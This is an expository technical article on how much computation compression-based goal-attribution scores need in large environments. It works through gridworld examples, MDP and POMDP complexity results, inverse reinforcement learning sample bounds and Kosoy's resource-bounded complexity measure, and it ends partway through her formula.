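# The computational cost of attributing goals by compression in large environments

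## What does a compression-based goal score measure?

Attributing a goal to a system means explaining its behaviour by something it is trying to bring about. A compression-based goal score measures how well such an explanation works. An observer describes the same behaviour twice, once by naming a goal and assuming that the system plans well for it, and once without mentioning any goal. The shorter the first description is compared with the second, the higher the score.

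The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that describing a system in terms of beliefs and desires is justified when it helps to predict what the system will do. He called this way of describing things the intentional stance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) works through three of his examples. Newton's laws give the whole path of a falling stone, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. For the neural network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo, the mechanical description is a very long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" takes one line.

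That one-line description predicts moves only for an observer who can work out which moves win at Go. The computational cost of goal scores starts with this planning, which the description leaves to the observer in order to stay short.

### Rewards, planners and code lengths

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a reward function that gives a number for each action in each state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

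In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives observations that depend on the state but does not see the state itself. For example, a robot that sees only the corridor in front of its camera may have to remember what it saw earlier to act well. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the MDP as the special case in which the observation is the state.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a planner as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. If the observer knows the transition rule, and the states and actions are few enough to list in a table, dynamic programming can serve as the planner. It computes the best action in each state from the values of the states that may follow.

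Code length is the number of bits needed to write something down under an agreed code. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard relation between code lengths and probabilities. If no codeword is the beginning of another, the lengths satisfy the Kraft inequality (the sum of 2 to the power of minus each length is at most 1). Conversely, any probability distribution yields a code in which an item of probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is optimal to within one bit. So a model that predicts an action better encodes it in fewer bits. The action takes 2 bits if the model gives it a probability of 1/4, and about 0.09 bits if the model gives it 0.94.

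Both descriptions take the environment and the observations as known, so they need to encode only the actions. Similarly, a sender can transmit only the answers to an exam if the receiver already has the questions.

### The compression gain

With these terms the score takes one line:

> gain = L(behaviour, goal-free) − min over R of [ L(R) + L(behaviour given R and the planner) ]

The first term is the code length of the behaviour under the best goal-free model, plus the bits needed to specify that model. A goal-free model predicts actions without mentioning reward. The bracket is what Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, calls a two-part code, which encodes the hypothesis first and then the data with the hypothesis's help. Here the hypothesis is a candidate reward R. The observer writes down R, runs the planner on it, and then uses further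 bits only where the agent departs from the plan or the plan leaves a choice open.

The formula stands for several measures that differ in detail. Orseau and colleagues average over candidate rewards, whereas the formula picks the best one. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares the probability of reaching a policy by drawing a random reward and solving for it with the probability of drawing the policy itself at random. The logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second is a gain over a goal-free model with no structure. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), also uses uniform chance as its baseline, and it has no term for the length of the reward.

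The term L(R) matters a good deal in the general case. Armstrong and Mindermann define a reward that equals 1 whenever the agent takes the action its own policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Every deterministic policy, including a stone's, is optimal for the reward built from it. Without L(R) in the bracket, an observer who may choose any reward can therefore explain any behaviour almost perfectly and learn nothing from it. Such a reward no longer gives an advantage when L(R) is included, because a reward that lists the agent's actions takes about as many bits as the actions themselves.

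Penalising complex rewards is not enough to identify a goal if the observer can also choose any planner. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward is compatible with every policy under some planner, and argue that preferring simpler planner-reward pairs does not solve this. Some of the simplest compatible pairs are degenerate, such as a reward of zero everywhere combined with a planner that returns the observed policy whatever the reward. An agent that plans well for R also behaves identically to one that plans perversely for −R, and the two descriptions are of comparable length. The compression gain avoids these problems only by fixing the planner in advance. It therefore measures how well a goal explains behaviour under a stated assumption about rationality, and an agent that pursues its goal in a way the planner does not model will score low.

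The observer must also choose a code for rewards. Grünwald points out that a fixed hypothesis can be very long under one code and short under another, so a two-part score risks becoming arbitrary. Xu and Rivera treat a reward as simple if it is non-zero in few places, but a code built on Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces an object) would rank many rewards differently. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Orseau and colleagues would partly agree, since they call their own result a subjective probability that depends on the observer's prior knowledge. A gain still gives a definite answer once the observer has stated the planner and the codes.

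### "Agents and Devices"

Orseau and colleagues give the clearest worked case. Their observer sees a sequence of observations and actions and entertains two hypotheses about the system that produced the actions. A device maps inputs to outputs directly. An agent acts to maximise some utility function, which is their word for what is here a reward. For each hypothesis they build a mixture, a weighted average of the probabilities that all the devices, or all the agents, in some class assign to the observed actions. Each mixture gets a prior probability of one half, and Bayes' rule then gives

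> P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where M stands for the probability each mixture assigns to the actions. The posterior is the compression gain in another form. If the agent mixture describes the behaviour in G fewer bits than the device mixture, the odds in favour of "agent" are 2 to the power G. Averaging over rewards in place of choosing the best one changes little when the class is small: with N equally weighted rewards, the mixture's code length is at most log₂ N bits below that of the two-part code and never above it.

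Agents make mistakes, and the model allows for them. An epsilon-greedy agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, choosing evenly within each group. The observer does not know ε, so Orseau and colleagues average over all values from 0 to 1 with equal weight. The integral has a closed form. For T steps, of which m follow the plan, with A available actions and bₖ actions tied for best at step k,

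> P(actions | R) = 1/(T+1) × 1/C(T, m) × ∏ 1/bₖ × ∏ 1/(A − bₖ)

where C(T, m) is the number of ways to choose m steps out of T, the first product runs over the steps where the agent took a best action, and the second over the steps where it did not.

The test domain is a gridworld, a small grid of cells with walls and four coloured balloons. Each balloon defines one candidate reward, 1 for reaching it and 0 everywhere else, and Orseau and colleagues solve the MDP for all four. Each device is a table that maps the kind of cell in front (six kinds) and the last move (four) to a next move, which makes 24 contexts and 4²⁴, or roughly 10¹⁴, deterministic tables. The researchers also average over noisy versions of these tables. Under their formula, if the system meets a context n times and always responds the same way, those responses add log C(n+3, 3) to the code length, so the first visit adds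 as much as a blind guess and each later visit adds less.

The experimenters steered a triangle around the map by hand and computed both code lengths, which they report in nats. A nat is the unit of information based on the natural logarithm and equals about 1.44 bits. The last column shows the compression gain, which is the difference between the two code lengths.

| Trajectory in Orseau and colleagues | As agent | As device | Gain |
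|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 11.31 | 18.16 | 6.85 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps (shortest route: 36) | 72.04 | 83.53 | 11.49 |
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 37.48 | 18.01 | −19.47 |
| Following the walls | 45.55 | 20.09 | −25.46 |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 144.11 | 141.64 | −2.47 |
| Towards magenta, then to green; one fixed goal | 92.14 | 64.49 | −27.65 |
| The same trajectory; agent may switch goals | 30.30 | 64.49 | 34.19 |

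The direct run to the magenta balloon gives odds of about 940 to 1 for "agent". For the circling triangle, the odds favor "device". If the triangle circles over open floor, a device needs only four contexts, each met about six times, and the formula gives close to 18 nats. The "agent" description takes 37.48 nats because none of the balloons helps to predict the circle. That is more than the 34.66 nats needed to code 25 moves as blind guesses among four.

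Other rows show the score's limits. The clumsy route to the blue balloon has a larger gain than the perfect route to the magenta one, because the gain is summed over steps and a longer trajectory can accumulate more, so the score does not measure competence. The random walk is classified as a device with probability 0.92, even though both descriptions are longer than the 138.63 nats of blind guessing, because the probability compares only those two hypotheses. The wall-follower's low score concerns only the four balloons. An observer might say that it wants to keep moving without bumping into things, but the experiment does not test that description because no such goal was among the candidates. The experiments use a handful of hand-made trajectories and no comparison with human judgements, which Orseau and colleagues suggest as future work, so they show little more than that the method behaves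 sensibly on clear cases.

### A worked example in bits

Suppose an agent in a gridworld of 40 cells makes 50 moves, each in one of four directions. Every candidate reward marks one cell as the goal. Under one of these rewards, 47 of the 50 moves are the uniquely best move, and the other three are mistakes.

Naming the cell takes log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits. The formula of Orseau and colleagues then gives the number of bits needed to encode the moves. Stating how many of the 50 moves followed the plan, a number from 0 to 50, takes log₂ 51 = 5.7 bits. Identifying which three moves were mistakes takes 14.3 bits, because there are 19,600 possibilities. Specifying which of three wrong directions the agent took at each mistake takes 3 × log₂ 3 = 4.8 bits. The 47 good moves need no more bits, because the planner supplies them. The moves therefore take 24.7 bits and the total is about 30 bits, compared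 with 100 bits for coding 50 moves at 2 bits each.

The 70-bit difference may overstate the evidence for a goal, because much of it may come from regularities that a goal-free model would also capture, such as a habit of going straight until something is in the way. If the best goal-free model describes the moves in 55 bits, the compression gain is 25 bits, which in the Bayesian reading still means odds of about 33 million to 1. The other 45 bits come from order in the behaviour that can be described without a goal, but a score with uniform chance as its baseline would have counted them.

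The score depends on the map as well as the agent, and a goal is easier to detect in narrow corridors than on open floor. On open floor, two directions often lie on equally short routes to the goal, so the plan leaves one bit to specify at each such step. If all 50 steps had two best moves, the description with the goal would grow to about 75 bits and the gain would fall to −20, even though the agent followed its goal just as faithfully.

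The contrived reward scores poorly, as it should. Suppose R gives 1 for exactly the 50 moves the agent made. Every move is then uniquely best, so encoding the moves takes only log₂ 51 = 5.7 bits, far below the 24.7 bits under the genuine goal. But specifying R as a plain list of 50 moves takes another 100 bits, for a total of about 106. Compressing the list with the goal-free model reduces the total to roughly 61 bits, which still leaves a gain of −6. A reward that merely copies the behaviour cannot beat the goal-free description, because its list of moves is compressed with the same model.

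### The ideal and its restrictions

In the ideal version, one minimum is over every reward a program can express, and the other is over every goal-free model a program can express. Orseau and colleagues also describe this version. They weight each device by 2 to the power of minus its program length and propose the same for rewards, which would amount to inverting AIXI, a theoretical agent that is optimal over all computable environments and rewards.

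No computer can carry this out because, as Grünwald explains for description lengths in general, no program can find the shortest program that prints the data for every possible data set. His practical remedy is to choose a description method restricted enough that one can always find the shortest description, but rich enough to capture many of the regularities that matter, and to accept that some regular data will look irregular. Goals add another difficulty. An unrestricted goal-free model can be any program, including one that contains a planner and a reward under other names, so it can imitate any agent by adding only the fixed length of the planner's code. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider a prior that also counts running time, together with a compensating penalty on agents.

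Every practical score therefore restricts both classes, as the gridworld does with its four balloons and its 24 contexts. Leaving out a reward that fits makes the description with a goal too long and the gain too small, while leaving out a good goal-free model makes the gain too large. So a practical score is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the ideal one. The last two rows of the table indicate how large the effect can be. Both use the same trajectory and the same devices, but when Orseau and colleagues let the agent change its goal along the way, the description as an agent shrinks by 62 nats, or 89 bits, and the classification changes from a confident "device" to a confident "agent".

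## How much computation does the exact score need?

Orseau and colleagues could afford to solve the planning problem for each of the four rewards in their gridworld. An exact score over a larger class needs the same treatment for every member, because the plan for one reward does not in general reveal the plan for another. The cost is therefore

> cost = candidate rewards × cost of one planning solve + cost of scoring

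Scoring takes little computation compared with planning. Once the observer has a table of best actions for a reward, computing the code length of T moves takes about T look-ups, so scoring N goals takes about N × T. When the agent may switch goals, Orseau and colleagues also try 50 separate noise levels, which raises the total to about 50 × N × T. Their method carries only one weight per goal and noise level from step to step and reuses the finished plan for each goal, so it doesn't have to score separately each of the 4¹⁰⁰ sequences that four goals allow over 100 steps.

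The goal-free side also takes little computation in this experiment, even though there are about 10¹⁴ tables. A table's response in one context is independent of its response in another, so the average over all tables splits into 24 separate averages, each with a formula that needs only counts. The average over rewards does not split this way, because moving a goal by one cell can change the best action at the far end of the map, and the observer has to plan to find out where it changes. A richer goal-free class, such as neural networks, would need training, but only once per behaviour rather than once per reward.

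### One planning solve

Value iteration, which Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s, is the simplest planner for an MDP small enough to list in a table. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, write it as

> vₙ(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × vₙ₋₁(s′) ], with v₀(s) = 0

where vₙ(s) is the largest expected reward that an agent can collect in n steps from state s, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that shrinks later rewards. The algorithm starts with a value of zero everywhere. For each action in each state it averages the previous values of the possible next states, multiplies by γ and adds the immediate reward. It then keeps the largest result as the state's new value. One pass through all the states is a sweep.

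In a corridor with a goal at one end, a reward of 1 for entering the goal cell, and γ = 0.9, the first sweep gives the cell next to the goal a value of 1 and all the others 0. The second sweep gives the next cell 0.9, and the third gives the one after that 0.81, so value spreads by one cell per sweep. Until value reaches a cell, all actions there tie at zero. After that, the best action is to move towards the neighbour with the higher value.

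A sweep needs about one operation for each combination of state, action and possible next state. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013) gives the number of operations in such a pass as proportional to M × N² for N states and M actions, because in general an action can lead to any state. In a gridworld, an action can lead to only a few states. If a move either succeeds or leaves the agent where it was, a sweep of the 40-cell grid in the earlier worked example takes 40 × 4 × 2 = 320 operations, and 100 sweeps take 32,000.

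The number of sweeps depends on how far ahead the agent looks. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that each sweep of a softened version of value iteration multiplies the largest remaining error by at most the discount factor, γ. The same bound holds for ordinary value iteration. With γ = 0.9, 100 sweeps shrink the error by a factor of nearly 38,000. With γ = 0.99, the same reduction takes about 1,050 sweeps, so assuming a more patient agent makes each solve take about ten times as much computation.

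### The number of candidate rewards

The table gives the computation needed to solve every reward in each of four classes on the same 40-cell grid, assuming 32,000 operations per solve and a billion operations per second.

| Candidate rewards | Number | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal cell | 40 | 1.3 × 10⁶ | 1.3 milliseconds |
| Two goal cells | 780 | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 25 milliseconds |
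| Any set of goal cells | 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.1 years |
| One of four reward levels in every cell | 4⁴⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²⁸ | 1.2 trillion years |

An ordinary goal, such as leaving a building through any exit, can be a set of goal cells. The solves are independent, so 10,000 processors would cut the year to about an hour, but they would still need about 120 million years for the last row.

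### Pruning by description length

The observer can use the code for rewards to rule out most of these candidates and still compute the exact score. A reward whose description is longer than the best total found so far cannot improve on that total, however well it predicts the behaviour, because describing the behaviour cannot take a negative number of bits. The observer can therefore go through the rewards from the shortest description to the longest and stop when the next description is longer than the best total.

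In the worked example, the true goal had a total of 30 bits. By the Kraft inequality, fewer than 2³⁰ rewards, or about a billion, can have descriptions shorter than 30 bits, because each adds more than 2⁻³⁰ to a sum that cannot exceed 1. Solving them all takes at most 3.4 × 10¹³ operations, or under ten hours, compared with a year for the full search. The observer can narrow the search further, because under any reward it takes at least 5.7 bits to state how many of the 50 moves followed the plan. That rules out every reward longer than 24.3 bits and leaves at most about 21 million, which take up to 11 minutes to solve.

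Often far fewer candidates remain, depending on the code. Suppose the code uses one bit to distinguish single goals from sets, then 40 bits for any set. A single goal then achieves a total of 31 bits, so the observer can discard all 2⁴⁰ sets at once, because each needs at least 41. Pruning works even for an infinite class of rewards if the observer can list the codewords by length and decode each one. Arbitrary programs do not meet this condition, because no general procedure can determine whether a program will finish.

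Pruning excludes far fewer goals when the behaviour is long. If the agent makes 500 moves with the same proportion of mistakes, the best total rises to about 220 bits, mostly because there are more mistakes to describe. Sets of goal cells that take 41 bits are then well within the limit, and the observer has to solve all 2⁴⁰ of them. A longer record gives better evidence about the goal, but it also requires the observer to consider more complicated goals.

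### Larger environments

Pruning shortens the list of rewards but doesn't reduce the computation needed to solve for each one. That computation grows with the number of states, and a state must include everything that affects what can happen next. Suppose the 40-cell grid contains ten movable objects, each of which can be in any cell. The objects have 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶, configurations, and the agent's position brings the number of states to about 4 × 10¹⁷. With four actions and two outcomes per action as before, a single sweep for one candidate reward takes over a century at a billion operations per second, and 100 sweeps take more than 10,000 years. Storing one eight-byte value per state would fill over three million one-terabyte disks.

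Continuous quantities lead to the same growth. To use value iteration on them, an observer can lay a grid over the space, and k steps in each of d dimensions give kᵈ states. A robot arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, has 14 dimensions. Ten steps per dimension give 10¹⁴ states, and each doubling of the resolution multiplies the number of states by 2¹⁴, or about 16,000. Kang lists dimensionality among the limits of the classical econometric methods for recovering rewards from choices.

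### What complexity theory rules out

A better algorithm than value iteration might avoid some of this work. Complexity theory sets limits on how much by classifying problems by how the time or memory they need grows with the length of the input. P contains the problems solvable in polynomial time, PSPACE those solvable with polynomial memory, and EXP (or EXPTIME) those solvable in exponential time. Each class contains the one before it. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) explain in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that EXP-hard problems are certainly intractable, because P and EXP are provably different, whereas PSPACE-hard problems are only apparently intractable, because nobody has proved that P differs from PSPACE.

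An MDP is flat when the input lists every state and every transition probability. According to Littman and colleagues, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that solving a flat MDP is P-complete. Linear programming solves it in time polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and bits per table entry. An observer who has the time and memory to write down the environment as a table can therefore usually plan in it too. Because the problem is P-complete, using many processors probably cannot speed up a single solve by much, although Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found an exception for deterministic environments. An observer with many candidate rewards can still use many processors by giving each one a different reward.

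The amount of computation can also depend on the length of the planning horizon. Balaji and colleagues study an agent that plans for exactly H steps, where the input gives H as a binary number. They prove that deciding whether an action is an optimal first step is EXPTIME-complete, which settled a question open since 1987. The problem is hard because a short input can specify a long horizon. One million takes only 20 bits to write, but value iteration then needs a million sweeps. This matters little for an observer who scores a recorded trajectory and assumes a horizon of about the same length. The record has an entry for every step, so the number of sweeps is no larger than the data.

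The grid with movable objects has 4 × 10¹⁷ states, too many to write out, so a practical description lists the objects and the rules for moving them. Lusena and colleagues analyse one such format, the two-phase temporal Bayes net. It describes a state by a list of features, and for each action it gives rules for how each feature's new value depends on the others. With n two-valued features, it covers 2ⁿ states. They prove that finding a policy whose value is within a fixed distance of the optimum is EXP-hard for MDPs in this format, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for all of them. Their proof uses rewards too large to write out in a polynomial number of bits, so it doesn't establish that approximation is hard when rewards must be smaller.

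The result for compact descriptions matters for most environments where goal attribution would be interesting. A board game, for example, has rules that fit on a page but far too many positions to list there. A short explanation, consisting of a description of the environment and a description of the goal, can therefore take exponential time to turn into predictions.

### Hidden states

In a POMDP, the best action can depend on everything the agent has seen so far. With four possible observations, a 20-step policy has to cover about 1.5 trillion histories. Lusena and colleagues state that deciding whether some history-dependent policy earns a positive expected reward over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. They credit the theorem to Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis and to Mundhenk and others.

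Accepting an approximate answer does not help in the worst case. Lusena and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimal value, even one per cent, unless P equals PSPACE.

Planning is hard even for agents without memory, which react only to the current observation. Lusena and colleagues show this by turning a logical formula, made of clauses such as "x or not-y or z", into a POMDP that goes through the clauses one variable at a time. The agent sees only the name of the current variable and answers "true" or "false". If the answer makes the clause true, the process moves to the next clause. Otherwise it moves to the next variable in the same clause, and the agent fails if there are none left. The agent receives a reward for getting through all the clauses. Because it has no memory and sees only names, it has to give the same answer every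 time a variable comes up. A policy therefore earns the reward exactly when its answers satisfy the formula.

Finding such answers is a standard NP-complete problem. It is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check, and researchers know no polynomial-time method for it. Here the goal takes one line to state ("it wants to get through all the clauses"), but an observer has to solve the puzzle to predict the agent's answers from it. Lusena and colleagues also show that even finding a memoryless policy at least as good as the average one is possible in polynomial time only if P equals NP.

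Madani, Hanks and Condon showed in 1999 that some planning questions about POMDPs with an infinite horizon are undecidable, which means that no algorithm, however long it runs, answers them correctly in every case. Discounting makes approximation possible, because rewards far enough in the future barely affect the total and the planner can ignore them. An observer who wants a computable score for a partly hidden environment therefore has to give the stated planner either a finite horizon or both a discount factor and an error tolerance.

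### The agent's beliefs

Under partial observability, the explanation must also include what the agent believed at each move, because the move's score depends on it. Suppose a robot needs to recharge and drives past the corridor that leads to its charger. If it knows where the charger is, driving past is a mistake, which takes extra bits to encode under the goal "recharge". If it doesn't know, driving on to search elsewhere may be the best plan.

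A belief is usually modeled as a probability for each state. After every action and observation, the agent works out how likely each state now is given its action, multiplies that by the probability of the observation in that state, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Choi and Kim, who extended inverse reinforcement learning to POMDPs in 2011, also had to track the agent's beliefs to compare its actions with those that would be best under a given reward.

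Planning uses beliefs in place of states, and there are infinitely many beliefs. The approximation methods that Lusena and colleagues describe choose a finite grid of beliefs, run value iteration on the grid points and interpolate between them. In the 40-cell grid, restricting every probability to a multiple of ten per cent still leaves 8.2 billion beliefs about the agent's position alone.

The exact score takes more computation when the observer is unsure what the agent believed. A full POMDP solution covers every belief about the current state, so trying a different initial belief only requires scoring the behaviour again. Trying a different belief about how the environment works, such as whether a certain door opens, requires a new solve. Unless the observer fixes these beliefs in advance, the description must also include the bits needed to specify them. If those bits weren't counted,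 a well-chosen false belief could explain away almost any departure from the plan.

### From the worst case to an actual trajectory

None of these theorems shows that a particular environment is hard. Lusena and colleagues acknowledge that existing algorithms are fast and close to optimal for many POMDPs, though not guaranteed to be so for all of them. They mention a well-known maze in which one bit of memory is enough for an optimal policy. They also cite work by Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko on POMDPs in which only a limited number of states share the same observation. The optimal policy for these POMDPs can be closely approximated.

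Some bad cases also come from the algorithm, not the problem. Littman and colleagues discuss policy iteration, which starts from some policy and repeatedly improves it. On a specially built family of MDPs with N states, a version that changes the action in one state at a time goes through 2^(N/2 − 2) policies before it finishes, even though the first policy and the best one differ in only one state. For N = 40, that is 262,144 policies. The usual version, which improves all states at once, takes polynomial time for any fixed discount rate.

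The agent also has computational limits. Where optimal planning is infeasible, the agent is unlikely to follow the optimal policy, and a planner that needs less computation might predict its actions better than an optimal one. Among the heuristics that Lusena and colleagues list is acting as if the most probable state were the true one, which requires solving only an MDP. An observer may use this heuristic as the stated planner.

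A more direct way to reduce computation is to compute only the values the score needs. Value iteration computes values for all states, but the code length of 50 moves depends only on the values of the actions available in the visited states, of which there are at most 50. With four actions per state, that is at most 200 action values, however large the environment is. The sparse sampling algorithm of Kearns, Mansour and Ng estimates such values in a running time that does not depend on the number of states. Starting from a visited state, it uses a simulator to draw a few random outcomes of each action, then repeats this from each outcome to a fixed depth. It then works backwards through the resulting tree, averaging over outcomes and keeping the value of the best action at each point.

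The computation does grow exponentially with the depth of the tree. With four actions and two samples per action, far fewer than a useful guarantee would require, a tree of depth H has about 8ᴴ branches. For the grid with ten movable objects, a depth of 10 takes about a billion operations per visited state, so the observer could evaluate one reward on 50 moves in about a minute. A depth of 20 would take 1,800 years. Shallow trees can't replace deep ones when the goal is far away, for the same reason that the first sweeps in the corridor left distant cells without a preferred action. In the experiment of Orseau and colleagues, the shortest route to the blue balloon had 36 steps, so a ten-step tree at its start would give all actions the same value and save no bits there.

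Looking only at visited states does not remove the worst case either. The theorem of Balaji and colleagues concerns deciding whether a given action is optimal in a given state, and a scorer must decide this for every recorded move. Restricting the scorer to visited states saves a lot of computation when rewards are close by and the simulator needs little compute, but the saving shrinks quickly as plans get longer.

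### Checking one reward and finding all of them

A large environment can require too much computation, and the observer may also need too many observations of the agent. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) studies this second problem for inverse reinforcement learning, without reference to goal scores. Much of the theory in that field aims to learn the feasible set, which contains every reward for which the observed agent's policy is optimal. The paper proves that learning this set can require at least as many queries to the agent as there are states, even in a linear MDP, where transitions and rewards are weighted sums of known features. In ordinary reinforcement learning, linearity is enough to make large state spaces manageable.

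The proof uses an environment in which the agent acts only once. It has S states and two actions. In every state, the reward is a number θ between −1 and 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. An agent that always takes the first action is optimal for every θ from 0 to 1. An agent that takes the second action in one state and the first action everywhere else is optimal only for θ = 0. A learner that has not seen the agent act in every state cannot tell which of the two it is observing, so it cannot know which set of rewards is right. In the grid with ten movable objects, the learner would need at least 4 × 10¹⁷ queries.

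A compression-based score does not need the whole feasible set, and for a single candidate reward Lazzati and colleagues obtain a much better result. They measure how far a reward is from fitting the agent by

> non-compatibility of R = best achievable return under R − the agent's return under R

where the return is the expected total reward. In their example, an agent chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup has a non-compatibility of 0.01. If the muffin is worth 0 and the cake 1, it is 1. The feasible set excludes both rewards, although the first is clearly the better account of the choice.

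The CATY-IRL algorithm first explores the environment without using any reward. For each candidate reward, it then estimates the agent's return by averaging over recorded trajectories, estimates the best achievable return by planning with the exploration data, and compares the difference with a threshold. In a linear MDP with d features and a horizon of H steps, the algorithm needs a number of recorded trajectories that grows roughly with H³d and a number of exploration episodes that grows roughly with H⁵d². Neither depends on the number of states.

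However, low non-compatibility does not imply a short code. A reward of zero everywhere fits every agent perfectly by this measure, since no policy can earn more than zero. But that reward does not help compress the agent's moves, because every action ties for best and each move takes as many bits to encode as it would under random guessing. Non-compatibility can therefore be used to reject rewards under which the agent does badly, but not to find the reward that best predicts its moves.

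The algorithm also relies on exploration. Lazzati and colleagues prove that non-compatibility can be impossible to estimate from recorded data alone, even with infinitely many trajectories. In their counterexample, the agent always takes the same action, so the records never show where the other action would have led. The agent is acting optimally unless that other action leads to a rewarding state. An observer who scores goals needs the same information, because a plan depends on the consequences of actions the agent did not take.

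Lazzati and colleagues bound the number of samples, not the running time. The same exploration data can be used for every candidate reward, but CATY-IRL must still plan separately for each reward it checks. Checking all 2⁴⁰ sets of goal cells would take about a trillion planning runs.

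## Should the planner's running time count as part of the description?

The compression gain counts only bits, so the planner can run for as long as it needs without affecting the score, even if the observer has to run it a trillion times. An observer could instead add a penalty for running time to the length of the explanation.

The observer's computing time can grow much faster than the number of bits that running time adds to the description. One planning solve takes 32,000 operations in the 40-cell grid and about 3.4 × 10²⁰ in the grid with ten movable objects, so the observer's work grows by a factor of about 10¹⁶. If every doubling of the running time adds one bit to the description, the first solve adds 15 bits and the second adds 68, a difference of 53 bits.

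### What goes wrong if planning is free

Vanessa Kosoy, whose *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) sets out a research programme for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, raised a problem with leaving computation out of the description length when she tried to define goal-directedness from behaviour alone. An optimal policy can be described completely as "optimal for U and ζ", where U is a utility function and ζ (zeta) is a prior representing the agent's initial beliefs about its environment. This description has length K(U) + K(ζ) plus a constant, where K is Kolmogorov complexity and the constant covers the planner's code. So an optimal policy is never much more complex than its goal and prior together.

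If running time is not counted, the compression gain cannot exceed the length of the planner's code, because an unrestricted goal-free model can include that code and imitate any agent. If the code takes 2,000 bits, the gain is at most 2,000 bits, whether the agent crosses a room or wins at Go. In a programming language with a built-in planning command, the limit would be close to zero. Program lengths are well defined only up to a constant that depends on the language, so we can learn little about the agent from a gain that never exceeds that constant.

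Andrey Kolmogorov knew that a program's length doesn't measure how much computation it needs. Li and Vitányi, in *Resource-Bounded Complexity*, quote his remark that short programs can restore some simple objects only through "computations of a thoroughly unreal nature". For example, a short program could play Go perfectly by examining every possible continuation of the game, but nobody could run it to the end.

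### The logarithm of time

Leonid Levin's Kt complexity is the standard way to add time to program length. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) defines it as

> Kt(x) = min over M and t of [ |M| + ⌈log₂ t⌉ ], where program M outputs x within t steps

Here |M| is the length of the program in bits, and the half-brackets mean rounding up.

When the description length includes the logarithm of running time, searching for information adds about as much to the total as storing it. Suppose a program needs an n-bit password. It can contain the password, which adds n bits to its length, or it can try all 2ⁿ possibilities, which adds about n to the logarithm of its running time. If the total included running time itself, the search would add an amount proportional to 2ⁿ instead.

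At this rate, a planner that runs for 2³⁰ steps (about a second at a billion steps per second) adds 30 bits. Value iteration over the 2ⁿ states of an environment with n yes-or-no features adds slightly more than n bits. Planning that takes exponential time therefore adds only a linear number of bits.

Counting running time also removes one obstacle to computing the ideal score, which is that no procedure can tell in general whether a program will finish. The observer can now reject a program once it has run too long. To find every description with a total of k bits or less, the observer runs each program M for 2^(k − |M|) steps. If no program is the beginning of another, the Kraft inequality limits the whole search to 2ᵏ steps, ignoring overheads. For the 50 moves of the earlier worked example, checking whether any program reproduces them for 55 bits or less takes 2⁵⁵ steps, or about 1.1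 years, and each additional bit doubles the time.

The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2002, applies the same idea to probabilities. One common form gives a program of length ℓ that runs for t steps a weight of 2^−ℓ / t, which equals 2^−(ℓ + log₂ t). *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* cautions that agents built on priors of this kind are typically computable but intractable.

### Which description pays?

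In the worked example, the goal-based description took 30 bits and the best goal-free one took 55. If both descriptions include running time, planning adds 15 bits to the first and 50 table look-ups add about 6 bits to the second, so the gain falls from 25 bits to 16. With the same code lengths in the grid with ten objects, planning adds 68 bits and the gain becomes −37. However, the bits for planning are added only once, while the gain grows with the length of the record. If each further move adds half a bit of gain, the gain becomes positive again once the record reaches about 125 moves.

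That calculation holds only if the goal-free model is a simple table. If the model can be any program, it can again contain the planner, and both descriptions then include the same planning time. Those terms cancel, so the gain is again at most the length of the planner's code. The gain can exceed this limit only if the score counts planning time for the goal-free description but not for the goal-based one. Kosoy's measure does this, and so does a proposal by Orseau and colleagues.

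### Kosoy's bounded measure

Kosoy represents a policy as a program P that prints a Boolean circuit R, a network of logic gates. The circuit then produces the agent's actions one at a time, updating a finite memory with S possible states as it goes. If R were a neural network, running P would correspond to training and running R to using the trained network. Her complexity measure is a weighted sum of five quantities:

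> C = |P| + a × log(size of R) + b × max(depth of R, log S) + c × log(running time of P) + d × (memory used by P)

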